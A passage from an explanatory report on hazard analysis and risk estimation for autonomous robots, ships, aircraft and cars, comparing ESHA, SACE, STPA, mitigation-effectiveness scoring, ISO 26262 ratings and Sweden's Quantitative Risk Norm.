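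Dogramadzi and colleagues use the term "non-mission interactions" for a robot's encounters with anything that isn't part of its task. For the robot waiter, these might include a guide dog, a hole in the floor or a toddler. The team concluded that handling such encounters could be the great majority of an autonomous robot's work. A café robot must handle them by itself because it lacks the protective barriers of a driverless railway. The team found the same gap in other published work. One analysis of a walking aid that drives itself across a room to a seated user listed no hazards from anything else that might be in the room.

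### How the survey classifies the environment

ESHA examines the robot's surroundings first and leaves its internal failures to a later conventional analysis. No list of objects by name could be complete, so Dogramadzi and colleagues sorted objects by properties that a robot's sensors might register, such as shape and movement. The category names serve as the guidewords.

| Class | Guidewords | Examples in a care home |
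|---|---|---|
| Environmental features | Terrain areas, terrain surfaces, terrain features, ambient conditions, other features | Corridors, polished tiles, full-height mirrors, sunlight |
| Obstacles and simple objects | Point, linear, surface and volumetric obstacles (volumetric ones may be immovable, movable or moving) | Lamps, cables, spilt beads, wheelchairs |
| Agents, which move with a purpose | Automatic systems, autonomous systems and other robots, animals, humans | Cleaning robots, cats, visitors, children playing with the robot |

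The argument for this scheme is that it covers everything. Everything is either part of the background or an object, and the sensors register every object as a point, a line, a surface or a solid. Where the team could not show by logic that a list of categories was complete, as with environmental features, it added "other". The team admits that its choice of categories is arbitrary, since many other schemes would also cover everything. The categories should therefore be judged by whether they help people think of hazards.

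For each item, the analysts write down how the robot should interact with it, how that interaction could go wrong, what the consequences would be and how to prevent them. In one trial, on a robot that searches damaged buildings, a group used three prompts to identify what could go wrong: failure to interact, too little interaction and too much. For a fire, the group used these to identify that the robot might not find it, might not get close enough to it or might drive into it.

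### A guide robot at the top of the stairs

The most complete early trial was a 2012 master's dissertation at the laboratory on a wheeled robot that guides elderly residents around a care home. The robot waits at a fixed spot until somebody calls it, then asks for a destination and leads the way at the resident's walking pace. The resident keeps a hand on top of the robot, where touch sensors detect whether the hand is still there.

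The student's worksheet treats the staircase as follows.

- **Interaction:** the robot can't climb stairs, so it should treat them as a wall.
- **Failure:** it doesn't notice the stairs and drives on.
- **Consequences:** it falls downstairs, damages itself and the building, or hits the user. If it gets stuck with its wheels spinning, they may burn someone.
- **Built-in measures:** soft materials, a gate at the stairs, or a care home without stairs.
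- **Active safeguards:** a sensor pointed at the floor, a bumper and a protective stop.
- **Instructions:** teach users that the robot can't climb stairs.

A single word led to this useful set of precautions. But the entry omits what may be the worst outcome, a frail resident with a hand on the robot following it over the top step. Dogramadzi and colleagues concede that an expert might challenge some of the student's assumptions.

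The worksheet also has no columns for severity or likelihood, although the conventional table the team reproduces for comparison includes both. The team omitted these columns because it wanted to find hazards and did not attempt to assess their risk.

### What the trials found

The trials were small. At a workshop in September 2011, four people spent less than two hours on the robot waiter. Another group worked on the search robot during a tutorial, which was the group's first training in hazard analysis. One student did most of the work on the guide robot and listed the contents of a care home by brainstorming, without visiting a care home.

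Dogramadzi and colleagues also compared ESHA with the conventional method only loosely. Different people applied the two methods to the robot waiter, and the paper doesn't report how many hazards each method found. The evidence consists of the worksheets and the participants' comments. Participants said that ESHA made them consider things they might otherwise have missed, but they also found the instructions unclear, left one column unused and needed help from the method's inventors to finish. Nobody involved with the search robot had enough experience of rescue work to judge the hazards with confidence, and the guidewords did not make up for their unfamiliarity with the environment.

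Later trials have not added much. *Towards an Ontological Framework for Environmental Survey Hazard Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (Harper and Caleb-Solly, 2021) mentions further workshops, including one at the European Robotics Forum in 2020. The responses were generally positive but anecdotal, and they came mostly from robotics researchers and students rather than professional safety assessors.

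ESHA's inventors believed it could show that designers had taken all reasonable steps to foresee hazards for a simple robot with a few tasks in a predictable place. They expected the work to become prohibitively expensive as the number of tasks and places grew.

### The search for a complete vocabulary

Harper, who had helped devise ESHA, later accepted that the original guidewords lacked "any objective proof of completeness". Harper and Caleb-Solly proposed rebuilding them on an ontology, a structured vocabulary that defines kinds of things and the relations between them. The ontology's top layer would define the most general kinds, such as objects, events and boundaries. The middle layer would apply these to a domain such as roads, and the bottom layer to a type of machine such as a driverless car.

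They reviewed four existing ontologies for the top layer and chose the Unified Foundational Ontology. Even its most basic division, between things that persist and things that happen, had gaps, which they planned to fill from another scheme. They also wanted to add boundaries that exist only by convention, such as the centre line of a road. A camera registers the line as paint, but drivers on both sides steer by it, so a survey of physical objects alone would leave out its function.

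Harper and Caleb-Solly expected to complete the top layer of the ontology but thought there would be gaps below it. An analyst might list every element of a road (bends, junctions, straight sections) and still be unable to list every road that someone could build from them. The ontology would at least show where the list was unfinished, which would help the analyst decide where to look next. But it wouldn't show how often a vehicle would meet an unlisted junction, or what would happen when it did.

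They did not expect this approach to make a conventional numerical safety case valid, since hazards missing from the list would still make its totals wrong. They preferred to argue that the developer had reduced risk "so far as is reasonably practicable", which means the same as ALARP. The developer would show that it had considered every category of hazard and every practicable precaution, so that a competent engineer could not have been expected to foresee any remaining harm.

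But this argument still requires estimating some likelihoods, as it did for the truck, because Harper and Caleb-Solly say the developer must systematically compare the costs and benefits of each precaution. A care home can fit a cheap stair gate without a likelihood estimate, but it needs one to decide whether to move its residents to a building without stairs. Harper and Caleb-Solly also concede that a risk reduced as far as practicable may still be too high to accept, and they leave it to legislators to set that limit.

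### York's guidance: from interactions to decisions

Hawkins and colleagues tell developers to consider non-mission interactions too, and cite the Bristol work. Their SACE guidance has eight stages, each producing part of a safety case. They first issued it in 2022. Version 1.1, dated July 2026, mostly changes the stage on verification.

In Stage 1 the developer writes a model of the operational domain and then describes the scenarios that could arise there. Experienced people review the scenarios and may compare them with records from systems already in use. This comparison can reveal a missing scenario only if another system has already encountered it.

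In Stage 2 the developer identifies which scenarios could be hazardous. The analysts break each scenario into steps and mark where the system must choose what to do. For each choice, they list the options and combine every option with the true state of the world and the state recorded in the system's model of it. The analysis therefore covers both perception errors and bad decisions.

Osborne, Hawkins and McDermid (2022), in *Analysing the Safety of Decision-Making in Autonomous Systems*, tried this kind of analysis on small robots that carry packages around a university building in York. In one scenario a robot approaches a blind corner with an object in its path.

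| Option | Corner there, robot detects it | Corner there, robot misses it | No corner, robot registers one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue at the same speed | Collision | Hazardous | Safe, but the software has a fault |
| Continue more slowly | Hazardous, perhaps less severe | Hazardous, perhaps less severe | Safe, but the software has a fault |
| Take another route | Correct | Safe, but for the wrong reason | Safe, but the software has a fault |
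| Stop and wait | Safe but inefficient | Safe but inefficient | Possibly unsafe, because the stop is sudden |

The hazard in the last cell resembles the truck braking for a cardboard policeman, and an analyst who considered only missed corners would not have found it. The analysis led to a requirement that the robot slow to 0.25 metres per second near blind corners. The building's control system would enforce a lower speed at permanent blind corners, but it can't do so at temporary ones, such as those created by a bag left beside a desk. The robot must therefore also detect when it can't see as far as usual.

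The whole exercise produced 32 safety requirements. Osborne and colleagues then carried out a full guideword analysis, or HAZOP (hazard and operability study), of the same robots. It ran to 834 lines and found no further requirements for the robots. This is good evidence that the shorter method saves work, but weaker evidence that the list was complete, because both analyses started from the same diagrams of the robot's activities and would miss any hazard absent from them. The team acknowledges that an omission from the domain model could hide critical interactions, and that it had tested the method on only one robot system in a controllable building.

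Stage 2 also helps estimate severity. Hawkins and colleagues point out that a robot that fails to detect a person in its path might bruise an adult but break a small child's bones, and that a wet floor could make the impact worse by lengthening the braking distance. The single entry "person in path" therefore becomes several entries with different severities. The stage has no similar step for estimating likelihood.

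### Outside the operational domain

A system can also leave its domain, as when a storm blows a drone out to sea or an accident forces a car off the motorway and onto a minor road that its software cannot handle. For such cases, Stage 7 of SACE requires the developer to show that the system recognises the boundary of its domain, crosses it safely and has a minimum-risk strategy for when it is outside. Analysts can use STPA or a HAZOP to find the dangers there.

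Recognising the boundary is difficult because sensors rarely measure exactly what defines it. Hawkins and colleagues describe a farm robot that may work in rain but not in snow, so it has to decide when sleet has become snow. A car with a rainfall limit might use its automatic wipers switching to their fastest setting as the signal, provided this happens before the rain reaches the limit. Designers can also leave a margin. If a drone may fly in winds of up to 15 kilometres an hour, they can program it to treat 12 as the limit. They then have to check whether the system recognises the boundary too late, raises false alarms or switches rapidly back and forth near it.

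The best strategy outside the domain depends on the machine. A submersible that has sunk too deep can rise, but a car in extreme weather can't change the conditions. Handing control to a person may help, though Hawkins and colleagues say drivers can need around 35 seconds to steer steadily after taking over. At 30 miles an hour, a vehicle travels about 470 metres in that time, which could be the whole length of the village.

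Like driving the truck at walking pace, a minimum-risk strategy can reduce harm from a situation even when nobody knows how often it occurs. But the developer must describe the conditions outside the domain to plan for them, and Hawkins and colleagues accept that analysts can only consider conditions they can imagine. The strategy also starts only when the system detects that it has left its domain. Suppose the guide robot's domain is the ground floor in daylight, and a resident spills beads in the corridor at noon. The robot is still inside its domain, so Stage 7 offers no protection if the designers forgot about beads. For such surprises, the York team looks to resilience, the system's general ability to adapt safely to events that nobody planned for.

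### From a longer list to a risk estimate

Both methods add situations to the sum, and SACE also helps assess the severity of each one. Neither gives the frequency of a situation or the chance that it ends in an accident. For illustration, suppose the guide robot passes the top of the stairs 20 times a day, fails to notice the edge once in 100,000 passes and injures somebody in one fall out of four.

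- 20 passes a day × 365 days = 7,300 passes a year
- 7,300 × 0.00001 = 0.073 falls a year
- 0.073 × 0.25 = about 0.018 injuries a year

That is about one injury every 55 years for a single robot, but about nine a year if 500 care homes each have one. None of the three starting figures comes from the worksheet, but once "staircase" is on the list, engineers know what to measure. They can count the passes in an ordinary week and test the floor sensor on an empty staircase, where a rig making one pass every ten seconds would complete 100,000 in under twelve days. The proportion of falls that injure somebody would probably remain a matter of judgement. A survey therefore makes it possible to estimate the risk from the hazards it finds, but the total still counts the risk from any it misses as zero.

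Neither method shows that the list is complete. ESHA's categories may well cover everything in a care home, but somebody still has to think of each specific hazard. "Movable volumetric obstacle" covers both a waste bin and an oxygen cylinder, for example, and an analyst could list the bin but miss the cylinder. Dogramadzi and colleagues say that hazard analysis in general can cover the logical types of hazard, while the specific cases depend on the analysts' knowledge and intuition. The categories can also overlap. The student listed the staircase as an area and its edge as a linear obstacle, so anyone who attached a frequency to each would have to avoid counting the same fall twice.

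Engineers could roughly estimate how many hazards a survey misses by having two teams do it separately. If one team finds 40 hazards, the other finds 50 and 20 appear on both lists, the second team found half of the first team's hazards. If it also found half of all hazards, there are about 100 in total, and the two teams together missed about 30. The true number is probably higher, because people with similar training and the same guidewords tend to overlook the same things. The Bristol trials included no such comparison. Even an accurate count would be little help in estimating risk, because the missing hazards might all be trivial or might include the worst one in the building.

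A developer who had all the likelihoods would still need a limit to judge them against. The main claim in a SACE safety case is that the system is "sufficiently safe". Hawkins and colleagues take its definition as given, because it depends on law, ethics and the risks that people are willing to accept. To illustrate the difficulty, they cite a Law Commission consultation that asked the public whether an automated car should be as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who causes no accidents through their own fault, or safer than the average driver. None of the three won a majority. The researchers add that the engineers who judge whether a car's risk is acceptable are often not the people who bear it, and ask these engineers to document and communicate the basis for their decision.

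## Rating risk by weaknesses in control instead of failure rates

Nobody can list all the things a robot might meet, which are the starting point of an environmental survey. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) starts instead from the commands that control a system, and there are usually few enough of those to check one by one. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed it from the view that accidents happen when nothing keeps a system within safe limits, whether or not a part has broken. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) explains how to use it on real projects. The Ministry of Defence lets contractors use STPA but still requires a likelihood for each accident, which STPA doesn't provide.

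### STPA on a ship without a crew

In *Towards supervisory risk control of autonomous ships*, Utne, Rokseth and colleagues apply the method to an uncrewed ship that follows a planned route while a supervisor watches from a control centre ashore.

The analysts first name the losses they want to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them. In this example, the loss is a collision, and the hazard is that the ship fails to keep a safe distance from obstacles. The safety constraint is therefore that the ship must keep a clear zone around itself.

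Next they draw the control structure, a diagram of the commands that pass down through the system and the information that comes back. The supervisor commands a guidance system, which adjusts the route. The guidance system commands a lower layer of software, which controls the steering, propulsion and power supply. Radar, satellite positioning, cameras and other sensors send information back. The analysts also list the information each controller needs. To set a safe course, the guidance system needs eight kinds, including the ship's position, the type of each obstacle and the intentions of other vessels.

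In the third step they ask how each command could be unsafe. A command may be missing, be wrong for the circumstances, come at the wrong time, or last too long or too short a time. For the command to update the course, Utne and colleagues identify four unsafe control actions:

- The guidance system sets a new course that takes the ship too close to an obstacle.
- It sets a safe new course, but the ship doesn't follow it.
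- It sets no new course when an obstacle is in the way.
- It sets the new course too late.

Duration doesn't apply, because updating a course is a single event.

Finally, the analysts look for causal scenarios, the ways each unsafe control action could come about. Utne and colleagues give seven scenarios for the first action. In one, the ship's software classifies an iceberg as a cargo ship, and the guidance system sets a course on the assumption that the iceberg will give way. In another, the ship steers around several vessels and into the path of one it hasn't detected. The analysts then list whatever makes each scenario more likely, such as fog, dense traffic or high speed.

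Some of these scenarios can occur without a broken part. In a narrow, crowded channel, every available course may pass too close to something even when the sensors, software and rudder all work perfectly. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) describes a spacecraft whose legs vibrate as they unfold for landing. The vibration registers as touchdown, so the computer disables the thruster, as it should on the ground, but the craft is still in the air and crashes. Multiplying the failure rates of the legs, computer and thruster would not reveal this accident, even if those rates were perfectly accurate. An analyst would have a good chance of finding it by asking when disabling the thruster would be unsafe.

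STPA also has an advantage in an open environment, because an unsafe control action can cover situations that nobody foresaw. "Too close to an obstacle" applies to a kayak, a whale or a drifting container, even if nobody listed them. In the last step, however, analysts have to imagine causes, and that list is open-ended. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a more formal way to construct scenarios, partly because newcomers get stuck and partly so that reviewers can find gaps.

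None of STPA's four steps produces a probability. A command counts as unsafe if it would lead to a hazard in the worst conditions, however rare those conditions are. A course that is dangerous only when an unlit boat crosses it in fog goes on the same list as one that is dangerous every day. Utne and colleagues say STPA currently gives analysts no way to prioritise control actions, and VTT, a Finnish research centre, treats prioritisation as an extension of the method.

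### Scoring safeguards instead of estimating likelihood

Gregorian and Yoo (2021), two serving US military officers, tried to turn the results of STPA into a risk rating. Leveson supervised their MIT master's thesis, *A System-Theoretic Approach to Risk Analysis*, and the US Army sponsored it. The thesis keeps the familiar risk matrix but replaces its likelihood axis.

Critics object that a risk matrix based on component failures measures reliability, which is not the same as safety, and that many of the likelihoods have no basis. A new system may contain experimental parts without any failure data, so programme managers have to make the estimates up. Even plentiful data can mislead if it comes from older equipment in a different environment. Analysts may also confuse how easily they can imagine a scenario with how likely it is, and may play down risks that would be expensive to fix.

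Gregorian and Yoo interviewed 23 people who deal with risk in US defence, including safety engineers, programme managers and contractors. Some described colleagues who treated the risk matrix as a formality, or who prepared briefings to "make the boss happy". Organisations also used different scales, so a contractor and a programme office could mean different things by "low probability".

Their main example of a bad estimate is the battery in the Boeing 787 airliner. Boeing predicted 10 million flight hours between battery failures. In 2013, two battery fires occurred within 52,000 flight hours, and the fleet was grounded for more than four months. The observed failure rate was about 385 times the predicted one, an error of two to three bands on a typical risk matrix.

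Gregorian and Yoo replace likelihood with "mitigation effectiveness", a rating of how well the planned safeguards control a scenario. They adapt an order of preference that safety engineers already use. A design change scores 3, detecting a problem and responding to it scores 2, and training or procedures, the last resort, score 1. The analyst adds the scores for the kinds of safeguard present. Two safeguards of the same kind count only once, because Gregorian and Yoo thought putting a number on the benefit of the second would be no better than guessing a probability.

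| Safeguards | Score | Effectiveness | Matching likelihood category |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Least | Frequent |
| Training only | 1 | Somewhat | Probable |
| Detection, with or without training, or a design change alone | 2–3 | Moderate | Occasional |
| Design change with either training or detection | 4–5 | Very | Remote |
| All three kinds | 6 | Most | Improbable |
| Scenario removed altogether | None | Eliminated | Eliminated |

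To rate severity, an assessor scores how bad the accident would be with each safeguard acting alone, from 1 (catastrophic) to 4 (negligible). The analyst averages these scores and rounds down, towards the worse category. Gregorian and Yoo recommend that different people score the safeguards and the severity, since whoever designs a safeguard may overrate it.

Gregorian and Yoo tried the method on a hypothetical military helicopter that could fly with or without a crew. They focused on the interactions between the operator and the flight software, and found 67 causal scenarios. In one, the pilot misunderstands the state of the flight controls and fails to act at a critical moment. They propose a system that warns the pilot (2), an emergency system that takes over if the pilot doesn't respond (2) and better training (1). The first two are of the same kind, so they count only once and the total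 is 3, or "moderate". The severity figures are 4, 3 and 2, which average 3, or "marginal". Before the safeguards, the scenario was rated catastrophic and was in the least effective row.

Gregorian and Yoo judged that their safeguards would eliminate 30 of the 67 scenarios if the programme adopted every safeguard. In one of the 30, a wounded or ill pilot slumps onto the controls. The helicopter would monitor the pilot and switch to flying itself, or let a remote operator take over. But this eliminates the scenario only if the software notices the collapse and then flies safely, and the risk estimate was supposed to establish how reliably autonomous software does such things. Gregorian and Yoo accept that a new safeguard can create new unsafe control actions and that analysts should therefore repeat STPA after adding one, but they did not have time to repeat it for the helicopter.

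The formula can also give a system a worse rating for having an extra safeguard. Gregorian and Yoo use the example of a mountain path where a hiker could fall off a cliff. A safety net below the path is a design change, so it scores 3 for effectiveness, and it reduces the severity to negligible (4). A guard rail is also a design change, but a hiker who gets past it falls just as far, so its severity figure stays at 1. With only the net, the path has a severity of 4. Adding the rail lowers the average to 2.5, which rounds down to 2, or "critical", while the effectiveness score stays at 3.

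A better formula could correct that, but the score would still leave out how often each situation occurs. Suppose that in the village children run in front of the supply truck 200 times a year and funeral processions block its way four times a year. The same three kinds of safeguard cover both situations, and each time there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that they all fail. The expected number of accidents is 0.02 a year with children and 0.0004 with funerals, a fiftyfold difference, but both situations score 6. The score also doesn't depend on how well a safeguard works. A camera that misses one pedestrian in 100 gets the same 2 points as one that misses one in a million.

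The method is more useful for deciding what to build. Engineers can apply it before a detailed design exists, when changes are easy to make, and they can see at once where a project relies on training alone. Gregorian and Yoo also grouped the 67 scenarios into 39 narrower hazards and rated those, which they preferred. A safeguard against a hazardous state, such as flying too close to another aircraft, can work against causes nobody thought of, much as a lower speed limit protects villagers in situations nobody listed. Gregorian and Yoo had no conventional assessment of the same helicopter to compare with theirs, so the trial doesn't show whether the new ratings were more accurate.

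### Two ways to model the likelihood

Utne and colleagues wanted to keep likelihood and use STPA to decide what it depends on. They turned their analysis of the ship into a Bayesian network, a graph in which each node is something uncertain, such as visibility, and each arrow is an influence. Each node has a table with the probability of each of its states for every combination of states of the nodes that point to it.

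The layout comes from the results of STPA. The hazard is the end node, and the unsafe control actions point to it. Each scenario becomes a node that influences an unsafe control action, directly or through another scenario, and the causal factors are the inputs. For example, the classification of the iceberg influences the prediction of what it will do next, which influences the choice of course.

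One benefit of the network is that it includes shared causes. Weather points to four of the seven scenario nodes because a storm can at once make the ship's position less certain, make other vessels harder to track, leave fewer safe courses and make the chosen course harder to follow. Multiplying four separate probabilities would miss this shared cause, as it did for the truck's two brake circuits.

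Utne and colleagues suggest states for each node in the network, such as "low", "medium" and "high", but leave the probability tables outside the scope of the paper. The probabilities could come from sensors, historical records and expert judgement. Utne and colleagues intend the ship's control system to update the network during a voyage, and they admit that filling in the tables can be demanding. Five scenario nodes point directly to the first unsafe control action, four with three suggested states each and one with two, so each of the 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 162 combinations needs a probability. No autonomous ship has sailed long enough to provide a frequency for a combination such as the one in which the ship knows its own position, predicts the other vessel's intentions imprecisely, detects it late, has a safe course available and follows that course badly.

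A completed network would still give only the chance that the ship comes too close to an obstacle. To estimate the risk to life, analysts would also need the chance that a close approach ends in a collision and the number of people the collision would kill.

Downes and Chung get some of the numbers in *Hazards in Advising Autonomy* from simulation. They use system dynamics, which models how quantities change over time through feedback, to simulate an uncrewed aircraft and a light aircraft heading for the same landmark at the same altitude in poor visibility. The light aircraft's pilot is unaware of the conflict, and the uncrewed aircraft must stay at least 500 feet away horizontally.

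The analysts combine STPA with HAZOP guidewords. They consider seven ways the command to take avoiding action could deviate: it may be missing, wrong, early, late, too weak, too strong or in conflict with another command. They then check the control loop for design flaws that could cause each deviation. Simulation is useful here because the danger depends on timing. If two aircraft approach each other at a combined 200 knots, the gap closes by about 100 metres a second, so a turn that starts five seconds late starts about 500 metres closer. Unlike a table of guidewords, a simulation can show whether that leaves 500 feet of separation.

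Downes and Chung feed the simulated flights into a Bayesian network to infer which deviations and flaws probably caused a near miss. Other researchers had built a network for ship navigation from accident data, but Downes and Chung had no such data and built part of theirs from the HAZOP table, with tables of belief for the consequences of each deviation. In the version they show, the other aircraft has a 50% chance of approaching head-on, and a one in three chance each of appearing to the left, to the right or behind. These equal odds reflect a lack of information about real traffic. They planned to send specialists a questionnaire to see whether they reached the same conclusions as the models.

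In the sum over situations, simulation helps estimate the chance of an accident once the two aircraft are on course to meet, but not how often a light aircraft would be there. That frequency has to come from traffic records or a guess.

### Four methods in the mining industry

Mining companies already run driverless trucks among people, and in 2015 one of these trucks collided with a crewed water cart and slightly injured its driver. In *Human-system integration risk assessment for automation in mining*, Hassall, Seligmann and colleagues compared four ways of identifying such risks. They held three one-day workshops in 2021, each with eight or nine people from the industry. The workshops covered, in order, driverless haul trucks, automated underground longwall mining and a remotely controlled coal processing plant, all at hypothetical sites.

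Each group tried the methods in the same order, with about 75 minutes for each. They began with a preliminary hazard analysis, a guided discussion of what could go wrong. They then used failure mode, effects and criticality analysis (FMECA) to consider how each component or function could fail. Next, they used Strategies Analysis for Enhancing Resilience (SAfER) to examine how people might make decisions, for instance by following a procedure, copying a colleague or guessing. STPA came last, when the participants were presumably most tired but also knew the site best.

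| Method | Overall effectiveness (out of 5) | Ease of learning (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| SAfER | 3.96 | 3.50 |
| STPA | 3.83 | 3.25 |
| Preliminary hazard analysis | 3.78 | 3.78 |
| FMECA | 3.70 | 3.63 |

The effectiveness scores are too close to support a ranking. Hassall and colleagues have no survey responses from after the haul truck workshop, and most questions in the other two surveys received two to five answers. The scores also measure participants' opinions of the methods. The researchers report that all four methods identified similar information.

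The comments are more helpful. Participants liked drawing the control structure, which helped the group agree on how the system worked. They rated STPA higher for identifying threats (4.0 in the longwall group and 4.33 in the plant group) than for assessing the size of impacts (3.4 and 3.67). The samples are tiny, but this is what one would expect from a method that doesn't rate risk.

Hassall and colleagues concluded that no single method was enough and proposed a hybrid for further research. Analysts would draw a new system's control structure, use the STPA prompts to find failures, and then rank each failure's risk by its estimated impact and likelihood. The Norwegian engineers also went back to estimating likelihood after using STPA to find the dangers.

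### Can a rating without likelihood be compared with a limit?

Limits on tolerable risk, like the Health and Safety Executive's, are usually frequencies. Utne and colleagues cite the International Maritime Organization's proposed limits for new ships, which are 1 in 10,000 a year for crew and 1 in 100,000 for passengers and third parties. If the truck's safeguards are rated only as "very effective", nobody can tell whether the villagers' risk is above or below any of these limits. The supplier also can't add up the scores for different scenarios, or work out how many lives a £50,000 device would save.

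One could reply, based on Gregorian and Yoo's case against probability, that an invented number can't be compared with a limit either, even though it looks as if it can. A safety committee that trusted Boeing's figure would have been worse off than one that knew it had no figure. This reply seems right for the truck's unlisted situations, where the plausible range spans a factor of 1,000.

It is less persuasive as a reason to stop estimating likelihood altogether. Engineers have good failure records for some parts of the truck, including the brakes, and would lose information by replacing those failure rates with a score. Experience can also show that a failure rate is wrong. If Boeing's batteries had failed at random once in 10 million hours, the chance of two or more failures in 52,000 hours would have been about 1 in 74,000, so two fires were enough to discredit the estimate. A rating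 of "moderately effective" doesn't imply any particular number of fires, so it is hard to see what accident record would prove it wrong.

Gregorian and Yoo also weaken their case by matching each score to a likelihood category. They would rather use effectiveness alone, but they added the categories to comply with the US military safety standard and to satisfy organisations that insist on using probability. A committee that sees "remote" on a matrix will read it as a frequency, even though the analyst has established only that the design includes, for example, an automatic braking system and a speed limit.

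A rating of safeguards is better suited to showing that a risk is as low as reasonably practicable, because a supplier who relies on a warning sign where an affordable design change would work has to justify that choice. The rating can't show that the remaining risk is below the upper limit, which still requires a numerical estimate.

STPA can at least help the supplier decide which failure rate to measure. If many of the truck's scenarios involve a failure to brake for a person, engineers can test the braking command repeatedly on a closed track, using dummies that step out from behind a parked van. The resulting failure rate would cover only the kinds of pedestrian the engineers had thought to imitate, which might not include, for example, a man carrying a door.

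## Automated cars in Sweden: limits on how often each kind of harm may occur

Gregorian and Yoo replaced doubtful likelihoods with a score. A group of Swedish researchers and car engineers keeps likelihood as a number but uses it as a limit at the start of the analysis. They decide how often each kind of harm may occur, then require the car to stay within those frequencies. They were reacting to the car industry's usual method, in which experts rate one operating situation after another.

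### How car makers rate a hazard

ISO 26262, the international standard on faults in a road vehicle's electronics, requires a hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA). Analysts pair each hazard, such as unintended braking, with each operating situation in which it could hurt someone, such as dense motorway traffic. They rate every pair on three scales. One is "exposure", which in this standard means how often a car is in the situation, not how many people could be harmed.

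| Rating | Severity | Exposure | Controllability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Light or moderate injuries | Less than once a year for most drivers | At least 99% of people can avoid the harm |
| 2 | Severe or life-threatening injuries | A few times a year for most drivers | At least 90% can |
| 3 | Life-threatening or fatal injuries | Once a month or more for an average driver | Fewer than 90% can |
| 4 | (not used) | Almost every drive | (not used) |

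The three ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A to D. Hazards below A are rated QM, for "quality management", which carries no special requirements. The standard prints the results as a grid, which is equivalent to adding the three numbers. A total of 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A and anything lower gives QM. Suppose a truck's brakes can fail in a way that kills someone (3), on a hill it drives down on almost every trip (4), and one driver in five couldn't avoid the collision (3). The total is 10, so the hazard is ASIL D.

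A higher level requires more rigorous and more expensive development. Khastgir, Birrell and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Increased Reliability by Objectification of Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment (HARA)*, point out that this gives car makers a reason to prefer low ratings.

The levels also don't correspond to any stated frequency of harm. According to *Risk Management Core* (2023), ISO 26262 gives neither the acceptance criteria used to define the levels nor the amount of risk reduction each one must achieve. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) gives an example in which the risk from one scenario may be at most one in a billion hours. From that limit, an analyst can calculate that the car may fail in that scenario 5 times in 10 million, whereas the conventional rating gives only the label "ASIL B".

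### Twelve experts and a driverless pod

Khastgir and colleagues tested whether experts agree on these ratings. They recruited 12 people with experience of automotive safety assessments, eight of whom had taken part in international committee discussions on ISO 26262. The participants worked in three groups of four to assess a driverless pod with a top speed of 25 kilometres an hour, an emergency stop button and no steering wheel or pedals. Each group rated the same two events in four 25-minute rounds. The researchers reshuffled the groups after the first and third rounds.

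Explicit rules were handed out before the third round. They based severity on the type of obstacle and the speeds involved, and controllability on braking strength, distance, speed and the time left before a collision.

| Round | Rules | Pod drives into a pedestrian or cyclist | Pod brakes when it shouldn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | A, B and C | QM, A and B |
| 2 | No | QM, C and C | QM, A and A |
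| 3 | Yes | Three different levels | Three different levels |
| 4 | Yes | Up to two levels apart | All A |

In the second round, one group thought the pod driving into someone needed no special measures, while the other two rated it one level below the maximum. The rules then helped less than the researchers had hoped. In the last round, all three groups rated the braking event A, but one group rated its severity 2 and the others 1, so differences on the other scales must have offset this. The groups had agreed on the severity of the collision with a pedestrian or cyclist without the rules, but disagreed once they had them. Controllability ratings became more varied for both events.

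The researchers wrote no rules for rating exposure because they expected everyone to choose the highest class. But for the collision event, the exposure ratings varied more than the other two.

The groups attributed their disagreements to differences in experience, training and culture. They had also received a shortened version of the rules and filled the gaps with their own assumptions, for instance about the angle of a collision. Some of the rules also look doubtful. When an obstacle is less than 6 metres and less than a second away, a pod travelling below 11 kilometres an hour counts under the rules as harder to control than one at 11 to 16, although the slower pod needs less braking to stop in time.

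Three groups and two events are too few to measure disagreement across the industry. Better rules might well bring the ratings closer together, but the ratings will still be wrong if the experts all apply the same bad rule.

### Why the Swedish group dropped the list of situations

Warg, Johansson and colleagues (2020) raised deeper objections in *The Quantitative Risk Norm*. Most of these researchers worked for the research institute RISE, Volvo or the software firm Zenuity, and they developed their method in a joint project that ran from January 2017 to March 2020. In the project's final report, *ESPLANADE*, Warg (2020) describes listing the operating situations as both "intractable" and "unnecessary".

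It is intractable because the list has no end, as the truck's supplier found in the village. The argument for "unnecessary" is that an automated car's decisions determine which situations it meets. In an ordinary car, the analyst can take exposure from statistics on how people drive, because the brakes don't determine the route. But an automated car that slows down early near parked vans will rarely need an emergency stop beside one. An analyst who fixes the frequency of emergency stops beforehand has assumed something about the design that the analysis was supposed to assess.

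Warg and colleagues give the example of a fault that limits a car's braking to 4 metres per second squared on dry asphalt. A human driver who expects full braking may hit someone, but the same fault may be harmless if the car's software accounts for it by driving more slowly and keeping a longer gap. The frequency of snow and of people crossing the road also varies by place and season. Warg and colleagues argue that using a single figure for either leads to a design that is overcautious wherever and whenever it is less common.

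Other researchers still tried to quantify risk situation by situation. In *Risk Quantification for Automated Driving Systems in Real-World Driving Scenarios* (2021), de Gelder and his co-authors multiply the expected values of exposure, severity and controllability for each class of scenario. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) was inspired by that work but objects, as the Swedish group had, that exposure depends on the automated system.

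### From limits to safety requirements

Under the Quantitative Risk Norm, developers first divide harmful consequences into classes, such as light injuries, severe injuries and deaths, and set a maximum frequency for each. They can also add classes with higher limits for events that injure nobody, such as dented bodywork or a frightened pedestrian.

Next, they define incident types. Most consist of the car, another party and a range of impact speeds, such as "collision with a pedestrian or cyclist at under 10 kilometres an hour". Analysts use injury research and accident databases to estimate the chance that each type leads to each consequence. A type is useful only if engineers can design for it. Warg and colleagues give collisions with haemophiliacs as an example of a type that fails this test, because haemophiliacs are more likely to bleed to death but no camera can recognise them.

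The frequencies must then satisfy an inequality for every consequence class:

**sum over incident types of (frequency × chance of that consequence) ≤ limit for that consequence**

The limit on how often each type of incident may occur becomes a safety requirement. For example, one requirement might limit the number of collisions per hour with pedestrians at speeds under 10 kilometres an hour. An illustrative limit for deaths is 0.00000001 per hour, or one death in 100 million hours.

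| Incident type | Collisions per hour | Chance of death | Deaths per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
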